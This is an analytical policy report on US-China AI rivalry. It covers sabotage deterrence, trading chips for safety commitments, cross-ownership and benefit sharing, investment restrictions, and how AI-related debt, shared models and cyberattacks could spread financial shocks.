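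Sabotage may only cause delay. Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet, a cyberweapon reportedly made by the United States and Israel, which destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010. Both countries still bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, but the United States and China both have them. The threat of sabotage also encourages states to bury or scatter their data centres, which would make any later treaty harder to verify.

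A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that nuclear-style deterrence cannot work for AGI. The first country to have AGI could win outright, so each side has a reason to launch an unsafe system before the other does. This objection is stronger against deterrence by building a rival AGI than against deterrence by sabotage, since successful sabotage would stop the leading country from winning. But a state that feared sabotage would also have a reason to work faster and in secret, to finish before anyone attacked.

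Researchers disagree on how likely such attacks are. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end of the range and Burdette and colleagues (2025) at the low end. If the low estimates are right, the threat of sabotage deters very little. Patell and Guest also criticise a later article by Hendrycks and Adam Khoja for stating that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them" without considering whether a state could earn that trust.

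### Chips for safety

The United States could also reward restraint by easing its export controls on advanced AI chips in return for Chinese safety commitments. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) urges Washington to reject any such deal, as it did in 2024. Singer, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, partly blames the two sides' different aims for the failure of that year's Geneva talks. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy specialists who wanted the export controls lifted.

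Singer thinks China now has its own reasons to work on safety. The Shanghai AI Lab, for example, has developed tests for extreme risks, and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said its results resembled his company's. If China would do this work anyway, the United States would gain nothing by trading chips for it. Sheehan also opposes such a trade.

The timing also favours China as the buyer, because it could use the chips for years after delivery, while its promise to test models more carefully could lapse within months. Outsiders would struggle to prove that it had lapsed.

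The argument for a deal is that China has asked for chips. Export controls also encourage China to build its own chip industry, whose products would be harder for an international register to track. The United States has already agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 to China for a fee, with no announced safety commitment.

A trade would be easier to defend if China accepted limits that inspectors could check and received the chips gradually. The MIRI draft would similarly let members buy chips but require them to keep large clusters in monitored facilities. Another possibility is to adapt Patell and Guest's escrow idea by letting Chinese companies rent chips in a third country, which could cut off access if China broke its commitments. Beijing would then have a continuing reason to comply, but it might refuse to depend on chips that a foreign government could switch off.

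## Shared financial stakes and financial separation between rivals

A company that owns part of its rival earns money when the rival wins, so it has less reason to cut safety work to beat that rival. Researchers have proposed several ways to create such stakes between AI competitors. In 2026, however, the US and Chinese governments were mostly cutting the financial ties their countries already had.

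### How a cross-holding lowers enmity

Suppose two teams race for a prize worth 1, and each owns a share σ of the other's gains. The winner keeps 1 − σ and the loser receives σ. Enmity, which measures how much worse a team finds its rival's success than its own, depends on the ratio between these two payoffs:

e = 1 − σ/(1 − σ) = (1 − 2σ)/(1 − σ)

If each team owns a third of the other's gains, the winner keeps two thirds and the loser gets one third. Losing is then worth half as much as winning, so enmity falls from 1 to 0.5. The last column below applies the basic race model of Armstrong and colleagues to two teams that know each other's capabilities, with μ at 1:

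| Mutual holding | Winner keeps | Loser gets | Enmity | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | 67% |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 63% |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 56% |
| One third | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 42% |
| 40% | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 30% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0% |

Small holdings lower the risk only slightly. Going from nothing to 10 per cent lowers it by about 4 percentage points, while going from 40 to 50 per cent lowers it by 30. The example is only an illustration, and it assumes that both teams care purely about money, that all the gains from winning pass through accounts in which the other team has a share, and that nobody can sell or seize the holdings.

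It also assumes that holdings are mutual, but real ones rarely are. In early 2025 Google owned about 14 per cent of Anthropic, with no voting rights or board seat. If Google values its own victory at 1 and gets 0.14 from Anthropic's, its enmity is 0.86. Anthropic's other owners get nothing if Google wins, so their enmity is still 1. A one-way holding gives only the owner a reason to compete less hard, and in this case the reason is weak. The two companies launched new flagship models eight days apart in September 2026, although nobody can say how fast they would have moved without the investment.

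### Who would own and control what

Proposals for sharing the gains from AI range from a jointly run laboratory to a promise to give away part of a company's profits:

| Arrangement | Who would own what | Who would control it |
|---|---|---|
| Joint US–Chinese laboratory | Both governments fund it, and taxes give them equal shares of the profits | The two countries equally, with a chief executive from each |
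| Open Global Investment | Investors worldwide own shares in an AI company, perhaps up to 20 per cent per country | Mainly holders of shares with extra votes, under the host country's laws |
| Benefit-sharing agreement | Existing shareholders keep the company, but outsiders receive part of its profits | The company |
| Government stake | A government owns part of an AI company in its own country | Usually the managers, with the government as both shareholder and regulator |

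Goldstein and Salib's essay on DeepSeek proposes a joint U.S.-China AI laboratory with equal profits and two chief executives. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes that a leading American developer and a leading Chinese one, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, merge their staff, knowledge and intellectual property. Both governments would direct their AI investment to the new laboratory so that it had more compute than any competitor. The laboratory would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. The two countries would split the computing power for running the models about equally, because a country that could run only a few copies would gain little from having the same model.

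The argument for a joint laboratory starts from the fact that copying a model costs almost nothing. The leading country could therefore end a race immediately by giving its model to the other. But a promise to share would not be credible, because either country could hand over an inferior model and keep a better one secret. If the joint laboratory is the best in the world, neither country has to rely on such a promise.

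The joint laboratory would suit rival states better than a cross-holding because each government would receive the model itself, whose value for science and defence no dividend can replace. But each government would still have to be sure that the other had no superior laboratory in secret, so inspectors would face the same problem of finding hidden chips as under a treaty that limits AI training. Private developers would also keep competing unless the two governments outspent or restrained them. An equal split of computing power would require the United States to give up much of its advantage in chips, which its export controls are meant to protect.

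### Open Global Investment

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes a model that needs no merger. In the version he describes most fully, a single American company develops AGI and sells shares to people, funds and governments around the world, including those of rival powers. Another version has several such companies, which would be closer to the present industry.

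Shares with different voting rights would partly separate profits from control. Bostrom's illustrative share classes have 1, 10 or 1,000 votes per share. Suppose a company has 900 shares with one vote, 90 with ten and 10 with a thousand. The thousand-vote shares would make up 1 per cent of the total but carry about 85 per cent of the votes. The company might sell one-vote shares to anyone and reserve the others for founders and for citizens of countries that accept common rules on responsible AI. China could then earn a large part of the profits without being able to direct the company. Washington would probably insist on that limit, but it would do little to reassure Beijing about how the United States might use AGI.

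The host government would still regulate the company and could halt development until it met safety standards. In return, it would promise not to nationalise the company, impose punitive taxes on it or force foreigners to sell. Bostrom would back these promises with laws and treaties, and would put some data centres abroad, where another government could seize them if the host broke its word. He expects property rights to be harder to override than the rules of a new international body, because they are long established and many powerful people would lose money if the company lost its property.

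Bostrom accepts that rivals would keep running their own projects, since the United States might refuse to sell them the most capable systems. He expects foreign shareholding only to make those projects somewhat smaller or less urgent. The cross-holding arithmetic supports this, since owning 20 per cent of the American company would lower a rival country's enmity only from 1 to 0.8, and the American owners' enmity would stay at 1 unless they could buy into the rival's project. He thinks a rival might stop racing altogether if it became overwhelmingly clear that racing was extremely dangerous, but the danger would then probably influence the decision more than the dividends would.

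Parts of this model already exist. Anyone with access to American markets can buy shares in Alphabet or Meta, and Gulf state funds have invested in private developers. For example, Abu Dhabi's MGX has invested in OpenAI, and Qatar's sovereign fund has invested in Anthropic. These funds belong to countries with good relations with Washington, so their investments do not show whether ownership can calm a rival.

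### Sharing benefits without sharing ownership

A benefit-sharing agreement gives outsiders part of a company's gains without giving them shares. The best-known design is the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020. A company promises to give away part of its profits if they become enormous compared with the world economy. In the proposal's example schedule, the company gives nothing from profits below 0.1 per cent of world output, 1 per cent of those between 0.1 and 1 per cent, 20 per cent of those between 1 and 10 per cent, and half of anything above that.

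If world output were $100 trillion and one company earned $5 trillion, it would give away $809 billion, or 16 per cent of its profits. If the money were divided among countries by population, China would get about 17 per cent of it, or less than 3 per cent of the company's profits. A payment of that size could do a lot for poor countries but would barely change a Chinese developer's reasons for racing. An agreement meant to influence a rival would have to give it a much larger share, or provide access to models and computing power instead of money.

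Bostrom considers the argument that small shares might be enough because, if AGI created almost unlimited wealth, even a minute share would cover any ordinary need of a person or country. However, he points out that many people also want to be ahead of others, and making everyone richer can't satisfy that desire. The prospect of such distant wealth may also not reassure a government during the race, and he thinks shares that visibly rise in value might reassure it more.

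### Government stakes

Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, writes in The Wire China that the Trump administration was reportedly in talks with OpenAI and other major developers in 2026 about a government stake. Politicians as different as Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders have supported the idea of a public fund that would give citizens a share of AI wealth, and OpenAI and Anthropic have endorsed similar proposals. China's national AI fund, which started in 2025 with 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion), was reportedly finalising an investment in DeepSeek. Zhang thinks the fund's purpose is to align DeepSeek's models with Chinese chips and reduce China's dependence on foreign suppliers.

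Neither plan would give one country a share in the other's success. If anything, a government that owns part of a national champion has another reason to want it to win. Government stakes could still ease competition within one country. If the US government owned a tenth of both OpenAI and Anthropic, it would care less about which of them was ahead and more about an accident that damaged both. Any change in the companies' behavior would depend on the government using its shares to influence them.

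### Do financial ties keep the peace?

The closest evidence about rival states comes from research on war. Erik Gartzke, Quan Li and Charles Boehmer argued in *Investing in the Peace* (2001) that international capital markets help governments settle disputes by making their threats more informative. A leader who threatens another country frightens investors. If the leader keeps up the threat while investors pull money out of the leader's own country, the other side learns that the threat is serious and can make concessions without a fight. In pairs of states observed between 1951 and 1985, the researchers found fewer military disputes where financial and monetary ties were stronger.

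Gartzke's *The Capitalist Peace* (2007) measured financial openness by counting how many of eight kinds of restriction each government placed on currency and capital. Pairs of countries with open markets had fewer disputes. Once Gartzke accounted for markets, economic development and shared interests, democracy no longer seemed to explain why democracies rarely fight each other. Allan Dafoe replied in 2011 that the finding about democracy depended on missing data for certain communist countries and for the years before 1966, on the use of regional controls, and on a mistake in how the analysis accounted for time. When he corrected these problems, the link between democracy and peace returned.

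Dafoe's criticism shows how much the results depend on which cases the data include, but it does not show that financial ties are useless. Peaceful countries also attract more investment, so some of the correlation may exist because peace increases financial ties. The studies count military threats and clashes, not reckless development of new technology. They support the idea that investors can make a government's signals more credible, but they give less support to the idea that a government will accept second place because it owns shares in the winner.

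The First World War is the usual counterexample to the claim that economic ties prevent conflict. Britain and Germany traded heavily, and London insurers covered much of the German merchant fleet, yet the two countries still went to war. Gartzke and Yonatan Lupu argued in 2012 that the most closely linked powers had repeatedly settled their crises peacefully before 1914, and that the war began between Austria-Hungary and Serbia, which were less integrated. If they are right, ties can help two rivals settle their own disputes without keeping them out of a conflict that starts elsewhere. Similarly, a reckless third developer could draw two financially linked AI developers into dangerous competition.

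### Common ownership of airlines

Studies of common ownership examine how companies behave when the same investors own shares in several competitors. In a 2018 article in the *Journal of Finance*, José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu compared American air routes between 2001 and 2014. Large fund managers owned shares in most of the major airlines, and ticket prices tended to rise on routes where this overlap grew. The economists estimated that common ownership made prices on the average route 3 to 7 per cent higher than they would have been under separate ownership.

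Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone challenged this result in the same journal in 2022. The 2018 measure combined shareholdings with each airline's share of passengers on a route. When they separated the two, they found that the link with prices came from the passenger shares. Changes in demand for flights can affect both passenger shares and prices. The 2018 result was also sensitive to assumptions about who controlled airlines in bankruptcy. Azar and his co-authors had tried to isolate the effect of ownership by studying the fund manager BlackRock's 2009 purchase of a competitor, Barclays Global Investors, a deal unrelated to particular air routes. Economists still disagree about whether common ownership raised fares.

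Supporters of coupling face a problem whichever side of the dispute is right. If shared owners soften competition, AI companies might hurry less, but customers would probably pay more. If they don't, small and scattered holdings cannot be relied on to change what managers do. Neither study measured safety. Bostrom cites an estimate that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together control about a quarter of the votes in America's 500 largest listed companies. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft are among those 500 and still compete hard on AI, which suggests any softening effect is limited.

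### When one side can use the tie as a weapon

Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman warned in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) that financial ties can become dangerous. Global networks tend to run through a few hubs, and a country that controls a hub can watch what passes through it. The US Treasury did this after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when it obtained records from SWIFT, the Belgian system that banks use to send payment messages. The country can also cut others off, as when SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 under pressure from Europe and the United States.

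Farrell and Newman compared cases from finance and the internet, so their work shows how such coercion happens but not how often. Coercion may lose its force over time, because countries that fear it build alternatives. China launched its own system for cross-border yuan payments in 2015. But building alternatives takes years, and in the meantime the weaker party may fear its dependence more than it values the income.

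American stock markets give Washington a similar hub. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, cites a count of 286 Chinese companies listed on American exchanges, including Alibaba and Baidu. In 2021 the New York Stock Exchange removed China's three largest telecommunications companies after President Trump banned Americans from investing in them. China has its own means of pressure, such as its control of rare earth minerals. Financial ties would therefore be more reassuring if each side held something of similar value in the other's territory, because either side would then lose a lot by cutting them.

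### Washington and Beijing cut their ties

Both governments spent 2026 making such balanced holdings harder to create:

| Measure | What it restricts | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US investment rules of January 2025 | Some investments in Chinese AI, chip and quantum companies | In force |
| US proposal of 22 October 2026 | Most private investment in any AI developer linked to China or another listed country | Final rule due by 13 March 2027 |
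| Chinese guidance of April 2026 | American investment in leading AI companies without official approval | Reported but not published |
| China's Order No. 837 | Outbound investment that may affect national security | In force since 1 July, with details pending |
| Chinese draft export controls of October 2026 | Transfers abroad of 23 AI technologies | Proposed |

The current American rules divide AI investments into three groups. They ban investments in systems for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use and in models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Investors must notify the Treasury about certain other uses and about models above 10²³ FLOP, and other AI investments are unrestricted. The October proposal would replace all three groups with a ban on covered investments in companies that develop any AI system, including companies that build agents on somebody else's model. Holland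 & Knight's *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026) reports that the Treasury proposed the change because no single threshold can now identify advanced models and end uses have become harder to separate.

The ban would also cover companies registered outside China if their main activities are in China or a Chinese person can direct their management, according to Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls*. National Law Review's *Revised Outbound Investment Rule Extends Coverage to Biotech and 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that the Treasury could order investors to sell their holdings and fine them up to $250,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater. The Treasury has already fined one investor $200,000 for failing to report an AI investment of about $92,000, according to Dechert's *The Outbound Investment Net Widens* (2026).

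China has restricted investment both into and out of the country. In April, Bloomberg reported that regulators had told several technology companies, including Moonshot AI and StepFun, to refuse American capital in funding rounds unless the government approved it (cited in The Indian Express, *China to curb US investment in tech companies*). Order No. 837 set up a security review of Chinese investment abroad, with penalties that include fines and forced sales, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) says the government has yet to set the review's scope and thresholds.

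Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, is an example of how the two systems interact. It was founded in China, raised $75 million in a round led by the American firm Benchmark in 2025, and then moved to Singapore. Meta bought it for more than $2 billion. China's planning agency ordered Meta to undo the purchase, and Manus later announced that it would operate independently again, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026). The American proposal would make it harder for companies to escape US restrictions by moving as Manus did. A cross-border AI company therefore needs to satisfy two governments, each of which suspects that the company's deals help the other.

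### What separation gains and loses

The United States wants to deny China know-how as well as money. The US Department of the Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) refer to the "intangible benefits" that often come with American investment. A well-known investor can introduce a start-up to customers, advise its managers and help it recruit. Wiseman and Tang (2026), in *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*, quote Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, who argues that capital can speed up the development of militarily useful technology as surely as transferring the technology itself.

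This argument is stronger for some companies than for others. DeepSeek had taken no outside investment before its talks with the national fund, so an American ban could not have stopped it from becoming a leading developer. China can also replace some foreign money with its own. Start-ups like Manus have relied more on American investors, and American pension funds and university endowments have been major backers of funds that invest in China. A ban probably slows new Chinese companies more than those closest to the frontier.

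China's draft export controls target know-how more directly. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, they would cover core technology for models that were trained on "important data" and have at least 2 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) or rank among the world's ten best on certain measures. Open-source technology would be exempt. The commerce ministry says the controls would prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. The controls would also make a joint laboratory much harder to create, because a Chinese partner would have to contribute this kind of technology.

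Financial separation could reduce what the United States learns about Chinese AI companies as well as what it earns from them. National Law Review's *US Treasury's COINS Act Proposal Would Broaden AI Investment Prohibitions* (2026) explains that the American ban would still exempt publicly traded shares, so it would mainly affect private investments and those with governance rights. An American could still profit from Chinese AI by buying shares in Alibaba, which has reportedly invested in Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Zhipu. But fewer Americans would sit on the boards of Chinese start-ups, so the United States would lose much of its insight into those companies' plans.

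A complete ban would stop most of the AI deals that investors now have to report, so the Treasury would also lose a source of information. It received about 100 notifications of AI and chip investments in the first 21 months of the current rules. The loss for safety may be small, because notifications describe investments and are unlikely to reveal how carefully a company tests its models. Existing American holdings are probably also too small to make anyone less eager to win. The larger drawback is that the new rules could prevent holdings large enough to have that effect.

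### When coupling would fail

Shares can transfer profits but not military power, so dividends would matter little to governments that see AI as decisive for their survival. If the winner of the two-team race also gains a security advantage worth as much as the whole commercial prize, and each team owns a third of the other, winning is worth 1⅔ times the commercial prize and losing is still worth ⅓ of it. The security advantage raises enmity from 0.5 to 0.8 and the disaster risk from 42 to 59 per cent. If it were worth three times the commercial prize, enmity would be 0.91.

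The winner might also refuse to pay. If each team expects only a 50% chance that the winner will honour the holdings, a one-third share is worth as much as a secure one-sixth share, and enmity is again 0.8. Governments have often seized or frozen foreign assets. During the First World War, the United States confiscated the American business of the German company Bayer and auctioned it in 1918. In 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. Owners can also lose foreign assets in peacetime, as Meta did when it had to give up Manus.

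Bostrom's safeguards would impose greater losses on a country that expropriated the holdings, but one that had just gained a decisive lead in AI might be able to bear those losses. The holdings would therefore be least secure when the laggard needed them most. A company that learned it was about to overtake its rival could also sell its shares in the rival first, and its enmity would return to 1 for the most dangerous part of the race. A cross-holding meant to improve safety would have to prevent both owners from selling until the race was over.

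These problems are smaller between companies in the same country, where commercial motives matter more and courts can enforce contracts. OpenAI and Anthropic could each buy non-voting shares in the other, subject to antitrust law. But the companies with the most to gain from safer competition could also use such holdings to avoid competing on price, and a loss at one would weaken the other. The single-company version of Bostrom's model would reduce competition further by letting the government exempt the company from antitrust enforcement and hinder its competitors, so customers who disliked its prices or safety record would have few alternatives.

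Zhang warns that a government with shares in an AI company may hesitate to act against it on safety or competition, because a fine or a delayed release would reduce the value of the government's investment. The company might also take more risks if it expected a public rescue. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, caused controversy in 2025 by suggesting that a federal "backstop" could help finance the company's computing infrastructure. Holding the shares in a fund with no votes and no say over regulators would reduce the government's conflict of interest but not remove it, because ministers would still know that strict enforcement could cost the public money.

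## How linked markets spread AI-related shocks

Shared ownership also passes losses from one owner to another, whatever it does to rivals' incentives. By late 2026 AI companies had tied themselves to lenders, suppliers and investment funds around the world, mostly to pay for data centres. These ties add to systemic risk, the risk that a failure in one part of a system spreads and disables much of the whole. In October the International Monetary Fund (IMF) named an AI-driven market correction, rising government bond yields and cyber threats as the main dangers to financial markets, according to The Irish Times' *International Monetary Fund warns of AI-driven market correction in global economy* (2026).

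### When links help and when they hurt

*Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2013) describes two opposing views of financial links. On one view, more links make finance safer, because a bank with few partners is badly exposed if one of them fails. On the other, links let distress spread like an epidemic. A 2015 paper of the same title by Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi uses a mathematical model to show that dense links make a network of banks more stable when losses are small but spread the damage when losses exceed a certain size.

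Suppose a data-centre company defaults on its loans. Either five lenders share the loss equally or one lender bears it all. Each lender can lose up to 3 units without failing.

| Total loss | Five lenders share it | One lender bears it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 each, and all survive | It survives |
| 10 | 2 each, and all survive | It fails |
| 15 | 3 each, and all just survive | It fails |
| 20 | 4 each, and all five fail | It fails, but the other four survive |

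Together, the five lenders can absorb a loss of at most 15. Sharing a smaller loss can save a lender that would have failed alone, but sharing a larger one brings down four lenders that would otherwise have survived.

Separation only changes who bears the loss. When the loss is 20, the five lenders absorb 15 between them and pass 5 on to their creditors. A single lender absorbs only 3, so its creditors bear the other 17. If those creditors are households with bank deposits, the government will probably have to help them.

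The single lender must also owe nothing to other banks. If it owes money to a second bank, which owes money to a third, the loss keeps spreading. Acemoglu and his co-authors found that when shocks are large, a ring of banks in which each owes only the next is as fragile as a network in which every bank owes every other. Networks with only weak links between groups hold up better. A gap in the network therefore stops a large loss, but having few partners does not guarantee a gap.

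Banks have little reason to leave such gaps in the network. In a working-paper version of their study, Acemoglu and colleagues showed that banks consider how their failure would affect their immediate creditors but ignore the effect on the rest of the network. AI developers in Gan's race model face a similar incentive.

The model covers loans between banks. A fall in share prices works differently because everyone who owns the shares loses at once, even if they have never dealt with each other.

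### How exposed markets are to AI

Hyperscalers are the few companies, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet, that run the largest data centres. Most of them invested more in AI in 2026 than their operations generated in cash, so they borrowed, according to Realtid's *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk*, a Swedish report on the European Central Bank (ECB). The table adds figures from IMF economists Vamvakidis and Wu's *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (2026), Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026), Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) and UA.News' *ECB warns borrowing boom for AI infrastructure poses risks to euro area*.

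| Exposure | Size | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' AI-related bond issues in 2026 | Over $305 billion, about 8% of all issues by investment-grade companies | Bank of England, in Morningstar |
| Hyperscalers' debt and off-balance-sheet commitments | Over $4 trillion | Bank of England, in Bloomberg |
| 14 circular deals since 2023 | $300 billion in shares and $650 billion in debt, in exchange for $1.4 trillion in promised revenue | IMF, in Vamvakidis and Wu |
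| US technology and AI companies' part of non-banks' shareholdings | 16–26% | ECB, in Realtid |
| Euro area banks' commitments to 165 companies in the AI supply chain | €24.3 billion, of which €11 billion was unused in June | ECB, in UA.News |

Off-balance-sheet commitments are promises, such as leases and guarantees, that a company does not record as debt. The ECB puts these commitments alone at over $4 trillion, while the Bank of England's figure also includes ordinary debt. The IMF says hyperscalers account for 10 per cent of global investment-grade bond issues, up from less than 1 per cent in 2024, according to The Business Times' *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks*.

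Stock market value is also concentrated in a few companies. In October 2025 the Bank of England noted that the five largest companies in the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, made up close to 30 per cent of its value. That was the highest share in 50 years. The five include Nvidia and Microsoft. The figure somewhat overstates the index's dependence on AI, since these companies also sell phones, advertising and office software.

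In a circular deal, a supplier finances its own customer. Nvidia put $30 billion into OpenAI's funding round of March 2026, and OpenAI committed to five gigawatts of computing capacity using Nvidia's chips, according to *Nvidia-Aktie* (2026), a German market report. Suppose a chip maker invests 10 in a developer, which spends the 10 on chips. The chip maker reports sales of 10, although the money was originally its own. If the developer fails, the chip maker loses both its investment and the developer's future orders. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that such financing makes it hard to gauge real demand.

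Suppliers in many industries lend to their customers, and this works as long as the final users pay. Telecoms equipment makers such as Lucent did it on a large scale in the late 1990s. When their customers went bankrupt after the dotcom boom, the equipment makers lost both the loans and the orders.

According to Realtid, the ECB points out that much AI debt runs for longer than the useful life of the chips it pays for. A company may therefore still be repaying the loan on one generation of chips when it has to borrow for the next.

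### A sharp fall in AI company values

A fall in AI shares can reach people who own none of them:

1. Bad news lowers investors' estimates of future AI profits, and share prices fall.
2. Funds that bought shares with borrowed money have to sell some to satisfy their lenders.
3. Their sales push prices down further, and some funds sell other assets, such as government bonds, to raise cash.
4. Lenders charge AI companies more or turn them away, so some data-centre projects stop.
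5. Chip makers and builders lose orders, and households whose savings have shrunk spend less.

The second step can turn a moderate fall into a steep one. Suppose a fund has 20 of its own money, borrows 80 and buys shares worth 100, so its holdings are five times its own money. If prices fall by 10 per cent, the shares are worth 90 and the fund's own money falls to 10. To get back to five times, it must cut its holdings to 50 by selling shares worth 40, or 44 per cent of its remaining holdings. The ECB cited the recent collapse of an American hedge fund (a lightly regulated fund that often borrows heavily) as an example of bets on AI with borrowed money going wrong, according to TechCentral.ie's *ECB fears AI bubble and draws comparison with dotcom crash*.

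Markets went through the early stages of an AI-related shock in November 2026. The New Indian Express' *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and Nasdaq composite goes negative for the year* reports that the S&P 500 fell 3.7 per cent on Friday 20 November, leaving it more than 10 per cent below its 6 October record. Nvidia fell 14 per cent that day, and Anthropic, which had gone public a day earlier, fell 8.5 per cent. The main Japanese and South Korean indices each fell more than 5 per cent. Investors were worried about heavy AI spending and newly elected politicians who opposed data centres, and a scandal had just forced out Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

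Companies on the Nasdaq index lost more than $4 trillion in value that week, though prices later partly recovered, according to World Journal's *英國央行：AI舉債暴增 金融風險升溫*. Hedge funds worsened the swings by cutting their borrowing. But the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, found that little of the stress had spread to other markets. Earlier in the month, ECB president Lagarde (2026) told the European Parliament that hyperscalers' euro bonds had not noticeably raised governments' borrowing costs. She added that such borrowing was at an early stage and would probably grow a great deal.

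A second shock came on 4 December, after the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue had stalled at $50 billion, nearly 20 per cent below its target. Nvidia fell about 8 per cent and CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, about 11 per cent, according to NDTV Profit's *Is AI Boom Hitting A Wall?*. A report that Nvidia might delay a regulatory filing also pushed its shares down, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia drops nearly 8% as Nasdaq falls 2.4% in AI-led stock slide* (2026). OpenAI had not announced any spending cuts, but investors were marking down chip makers because a customer might one day be unable to pay.

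Banks seem able to cope with falls of this size. Euro-area banks do only modest direct lending to AI companies, but the ECB warns that losses could reach them through their strong links with investment funds and other non-banks. In the IMF's test of a severe downturn, banks with 22 per cent of the world's banking assets ended up with less capital than regulators require, up from 18 per cent a year earlier. Capital absorbs losses, which is how a lender in the worked example can lose 3 and survive. Even so, the Bank of England announced lower capital requirements for British banks on the day it published its warning, because it wants them to lend more.

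Cutting financial ties between the United States and China would do little to contain this kind of shock. DeepSeek's release in January 2025 drove down Nvidia's shares even though no investment linked the two companies. In November 2026 the losses spread to Japan, South Korea and Europe, and American restrictions on China do not close those markets.

### Models that react alike

Banks and asset managers increasingly use AI for credit scoring, fraud detection and managing investments. ECB research found that a shared technology can expose them to the same risks even if they use it for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the main economies, had raised similar concerns in November 2024, listing dependence on a few suppliers, correlated trading, cyberattacks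 and poorly understood models.

Banks that use the same AI model can make the same lending mistakes. Suppose a sound company applies to five banks for a loan, and each bank's model wrongly rejects one sound company in ten. All five banks will reject the company only once in 100,000 cases if their models make mistakes independently, but once in ten if they all use the same model. A mistake about a whole industry could cut off credit to every company in it. The companies would then struggle to pay their debts, which would make the model's bad forecast look correct.

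Trading models work much faster. If many funds use models that respond to the same news in the same way, they all try to sell at once and find few buyers. Prices fall, which triggers more selling. On 6 May 2010 a large automated sale of futures set off something similar in the United States. Fast trading programs began trading the contracts back and forth, and the Dow Jones index fell by about 9 per cent before recovering most of the loss within minutes. Those programs were far simpler than today's models and came from many different firms.

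There is little evidence on whether language models would make such episodes more common, but some of it is encouraging. In 2025, Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee, two Federal Reserve economists, repeated a classic laboratory experiment with language models in place of human traders. The models relied more on their own information than people do and were less likely to follow the crowd, although they did follow it when told to maximise profit. But traders can act alike without copying each other. Ten copies of one model, for example, may all sell together because they draw the same conclusion from the same report.

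### An attack on a bank or payment system

Suppose an AI agent finds an unknown flaw in software that many banks use, and locks the payment computers of one large bank at nine in the morning. The bank can still receive money but can't send any, so other banks' cash piles up there. By noon some of those banks are short of cash and hold back their own payments. Other users of the software switch it off as a precaution. By evening, customers of healthy banks have heard that payments are failing and start to withdraw their deposits.

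Thomas Eisenbach, Anna Kovner and Michael Junho Lee estimated how far the early stages of a shock could spread in the United States. In their simulations, an attack that stopped one of the five most active banks from sending payments affected 38 per cent of the network on average. The figure depends on how other banks respond, because less of their cash gets trapped if they notice the problem quickly and stop paying the affected bank.

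A smaller case involved both the United States and China. In November 2023, criminals attacked the New York brokerage of the Chinese state bank ICBC with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The brokerage could not settle trades in US government bonds normally and sent details to other firms on a USB stick. Press reports said it temporarily owed the American bank BNY Mellon $9 billion, which it repaid after its parent company put in more money. In this case, the brokerage's tie to its Chinese parent helped contain the shock, and the bond market suffered little lasting harm.

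AI did not carry out that attack, but it is changing how much time defenders have. Vamvakidis and Wu report that in more than 70 per cent of cases in 2026, attackers exploited a software flaw before its maker had any real chance to fix it. That share has more than doubled since 2021, when makers typically had close to 300 days to fix a flaw. World Journal reports that the Bank of England is particularly concerned about open-weight models, which anyone can download, because attackers can remove their safeguards. AI also helps defenders find flaws, so the balance between attack and defence could still improve.

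### Keeping a shock contained

Trading halts give people time to check whether a price makes sense. During the 2010 crash, a five-second pause in the main futures market was enough for buyers to return. US exchanges now stop all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent in a day, nearly twice the fall of 20 November. But traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it starts. China introduced a market-wide halt in January 2016 and dropped it after four days, two of which had ended early because prices plunged towards the limit. Halts work much better against trading software errors than against a justified loss of confidence in AI companies, because that loss of confidence will remain when the market reopens.

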